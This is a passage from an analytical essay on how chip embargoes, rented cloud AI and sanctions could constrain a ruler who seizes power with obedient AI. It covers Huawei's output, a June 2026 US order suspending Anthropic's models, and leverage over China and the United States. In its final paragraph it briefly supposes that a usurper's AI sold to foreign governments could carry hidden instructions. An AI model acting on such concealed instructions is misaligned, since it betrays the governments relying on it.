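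Even this output depends on foreign parts:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

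The longer forecast is better for China. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. The controls would in that case have set China back more than four years, and Nvidia would have moved much further ahead by then.

Satellite images give an independent check on how much computing power China has installed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment on the buildings of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much electricity its computers could use, and from that how many chips it could power. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 36,000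 and 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

Nearly all the chips at Horinger are probably Ascend 910Cs. When investigators took a 910C apart, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's largest sites may therefore reflect its success in stockpiling foreign parts more than what China can make alone.

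The next generation of chips will be a better test. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek says that its V4.1 Flash model already handles substantial customer traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes the company's plan to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT version at one site. On Epoch AI's figures, 160,000 is half of all the 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026, and those chips would match only about 80,000 H100s.

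Using a finished model is easier than training a new one, and a ruler who already had a capable model could keep using it without training another. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the training, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers can train on domestic chips if they have to, but at a higher cost.

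China lags the United States much less in AI models than in chip production. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that China was roughly six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Chinese companies have kept up partly by using foreign chips and learning from published research. So far, export controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its AI is.

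### Chips that are already installed

An embargo on chips stops a ruler from adding to the stock, but the installed chips keep running. At an illustrative failure rate of 10 per cent a year, 59 per cent would still work after five years. Engineers could slow the decline by taking parts from broken servers. The table compares such a ruler with a rival who starts with the same number of chips and whose stock grows by 50 per cent a year.

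| Years since the embargo began | Ruler's working chips | Rival's working chips | Ruler's chips as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 150 | 60% |
| 3 | 73 | 338 | 22% |
| 5 | 59 | 759 | 8% |

This would be disastrous for a ruler trying to win an arms race, but perhaps tolerable for one who only wanted to control the population at home. Better software also lets the same chips do more. If programmers or AI systems halved the computing needed for a task every year, the 59 remaining chips could do as much in the fifth year as about 1,900 chips could at the start.

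The number of chips a ruler would need is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues projected millions or billions of AI workers on 100 million H100s. At that ratio, Horinger could run between about a thousand and a million AI workers. A million might replace most of a medium-sized country's officials, but a thousand would be too few to staff one large ministry.

Because chips last for years, even a short gap in an embargo has lasting effects. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Reimposing the ban a year later would not take those chips away. Foreign governments that want to limit a ruler who later seizes power would have to restrict chip sales before the coup, when the country may still have a lawful government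 and a good reason to buy them.

### A small state that rents its AI

Most countries have neither chip factories nor companies that build leading AI models. A ruler there might rent AI from a foreign company, which would run the model on its own computers and send back the results. Events in June 2026 showed how quickly such a service can stop:

- On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an American government order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both for every customer.
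- On 26 June the government let selected organisations, all of them American, use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the order, and Fable 5 was back in general use the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew the models within hours because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that existing law clearly treats using a model over the internet as an export. Anthropic also disagreed with the order but obeyed it, so customers lost access anyway.

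The government issued the order because it worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking, not to punish a foreign regime, but officials could use the same power for that purpose. The letter that partly restored access to Mythos 5 listed the organisations that could use it, according to Tech Policy Press, so the government can also choose who gets access.

Losing access to an AI model would disrupt a government that had replaced its clerks with AI agents more than it would disrupt people who type questions into a chatbot, who can wait a few weeks or use another one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the withdrawal could also affect internal tools and autonomous agents that call the models automatically. If a ruler's tax office and police files depended on such agents, both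 could stop working on the evening of the order, whereas a freeze on reserves takes weeks or months to cause that much disruption.

Renting AI therefore weakens the argument that machines free a ruler from foreign pressure. The company that runs the AI has bank accounts that can be frozen, and it has to obey the laws of its own country. In the models of sanctions, foreign governments have to turn many officers against the ruler, but with rented AI they would only need to give an order to one company.

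The ruler could prepare by downloading an open model, which its developer can't take back. Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. Switching can be quick. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits to large AI chatbots rose by 10 percentage points in two months, to 13 per cent, though it later fell to about 6 per cent.

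Democratic governments are preparing too. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said in response to the June order that "it is never a good idea to have one option". Sandra Wachter of Oxford University told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never really felt it. The European Commission had already published a plan on 3 June to expand Europe's cloud computing, AI and chip industries. If such plans succeed, they would protect Europe from a hostile ruler in Washington, but they would also give a future European usurper the same protection.

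A ruler who ran an open model at home would still need chips, and would have to buy them before an embargo began. Foreign suppliers therefore have the most leverage over someone who seizes power suddenly in a country that rents nearly all its AI from abroad, provided that both American and Chinese suppliers join the embargo.

### A ruler of China

Someone who seized power in China would control far more industry than someone who did so in the United States. According to Kutcher and Singhal, China generates twice as much electricity as the United States and adds about $4.4 trillion of productive assets a year, more than four times the US figure. The chips Huawei produces in 2026 would fill about ten more data centres the size of Horinger, but losing the supply of foreign memory chips would reduce that number considerably.

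Foreign governments already restrict sales of the best chips and chipmaking machines, so they would have less left to withhold. They could tighten controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enforce existing rules better and stop servicing the older lithography machines that SMIC uses. These measures might prevent the ruler from overtaking the United States in AI, but the ruler would probably still have enough computing power for police work and administration at home.

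Wider sanctions would hurt more, because China imports most of its oil and sells goods all over the world. But the countries imposing them would lose a supplier they can't easily replace. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. China sells Russia most of the war-related technology that Western countries refuse to supply, but no country of comparable size could do the same for China.

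Foreign governments might not agree that a coup had happened. In China, for example, leaders do not take office through competitive elections, and outsiders see little of how the Communist Party chooses them. If one leader used obedient AI to take power from the rest of the party, the change could look like an ordinary reshuffle from outside. Most states would probably keep dealing with whoever was in control, as the traditional test of recognition allows.

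### A ruler of the United States

A ruler of the United States would control the system through which most financial sanctions work. The New York Fed pays the people the Secretary of State certifies, and the Secretary of State works for the president. The United States also borrows in its own currency and keeps its gold at home, so foreigners could not do to it what Western governments did to Russia. They could still refuse to sell it goods or lend it money. The timings below are rough guesses.

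| Who could refuse | What they could withhold | When it would start to hurt | Why they might not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines, parts and servicing | Months for servicing, years for new machines | ASML uses American components |
| Taiwan | Advanced chips | Months | It relies on America for arms and protection |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Months | It relies on American troops |
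| Japan | Photoresist | Months | It relies on American troops |
| China | Rare earths | Months, depending on stocks | America could cut off chips and trade |
| Bond buyers | New loans | Days or weeks | The bonds they already own would lose value |

Foreign chip suppliers could seriously damage the American AI industry, since Nvidia does not make its own chips. Chip factories in Arizona could not stockpile many years' supply of photoresist, because it degrades in storage. But the United States has more AI chips installed than any other country. A ruler who had already automated the army and the government could keep both running on those chips for years while trying to replace the lost suppliers.

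Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would also take a large risk by using this leverage, because they depend on the United States for their defence. An American usurper could threaten to withdraw that protection, or offer to maintain it in return for chips. These three countries and the Netherlands could probably stop the growth of American computing power if they acted together, but each would have reason to wait for the others to act first.

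China is more independent, and some evidence suggests it can extract concessions. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to resume selling Nvidia chips to China to get shipments of vital materials restarted. Lutnick had a reason to present an unpopular sale as necessary, so his statement isn't conclusive. A president would also give up some export controls much more readily than give up office. And China would probably use its leverage to win concessions for itself, such as better chips or freedom to act as it likes in Taiwan, rather than to restore American democracy.

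Foreign investors and governments owned roughly $9 trillion of American government debt in 2025. Threatening to sell it all at once would give them limited leverage, because they would need buyers and the price would fall as they sold. A central bank that sold $700 billion of bonds at 10 per cent below their previous price would lose $70 billion. The ruler could order the Federal Reserve to buy the bonds with newly created dollars, though this would risk inflation. The ruler could also block the sale of any bonds held at the New York Fed.

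Refusing to buy new bonds would be safer for foreigners and harder for the ruler to prevent. The American government borrows close to $2 trillion a year to cover its deficit. If lenders demanded an interest rate one percentage point higher, each year's new borrowing would cost about $20 billion more annually, and the added cost would grow as old bonds were refinanced. A government this rich could afford that for some time.

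Foreigners could also gradually stop using dollars, which would weaken American sanctions and raise the price of the $3 trillion of manufactured goods the United States imports each year. No other currency could quickly replace the dollar, but an American coup would give other countries a much stronger reason to build an alternative.

### Paying for recognition with AI

A ruler with strong AI might offer it to other governments in return for recognition, trade or transit. Governments have made similar exchanges before. Franco let the United States use bases in Spain in return for aid, and Taiwan has long given aid to the small states that recognise it. No government is known to have obtained recognition in exchange for AI services.

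Governments already bargain over access to AI. The European Union negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost access within days because of the American order. Leaders at the G7, a group of large rich democracies, then discussed a scheme to give trusted countries access to the most advanced models. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Lutnick led meetings on expanding access during the summit. If democratic allies will negotiate this hard for a model that can find security flaws, poorer countries might offer a lot for one that could run their hospitals or design their weapons.

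What a ruler could buy abroad would depend on what the ruler could offer in return. A small state that rents its AI would have no AI of its own to sell. A Chinese ruler could offer cheap computing and engineering help, but access to Chinese models would be worth little as payment because Chinese companies already give many of them away. An American ruler would have the most to offer and the least need for foreign approval.

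A ruler who bought recognition from a hundred small, poor countries could probably keep the country's UN seat, because each member of the General Assembly has one vote. But those countries have few votes at the International Monetary Fund and no say over accounts in New York or London. The ruler might gain more by offering AI to a country that makes a critical part or has banks willing to handle payments.

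The customer would also have to trust the ruler. A government that ran its ministries on a foreign usurper's AI would risk losing the service whenever it disagreed with him, and the system might contain hidden instructions. A cautious government would ask for a copy of the model to inspect and run on its own computers. Providing a copy would make the offer more attractive, but the ruler could then no longer threaten to cut off the AI if the customer withdrew recognition.
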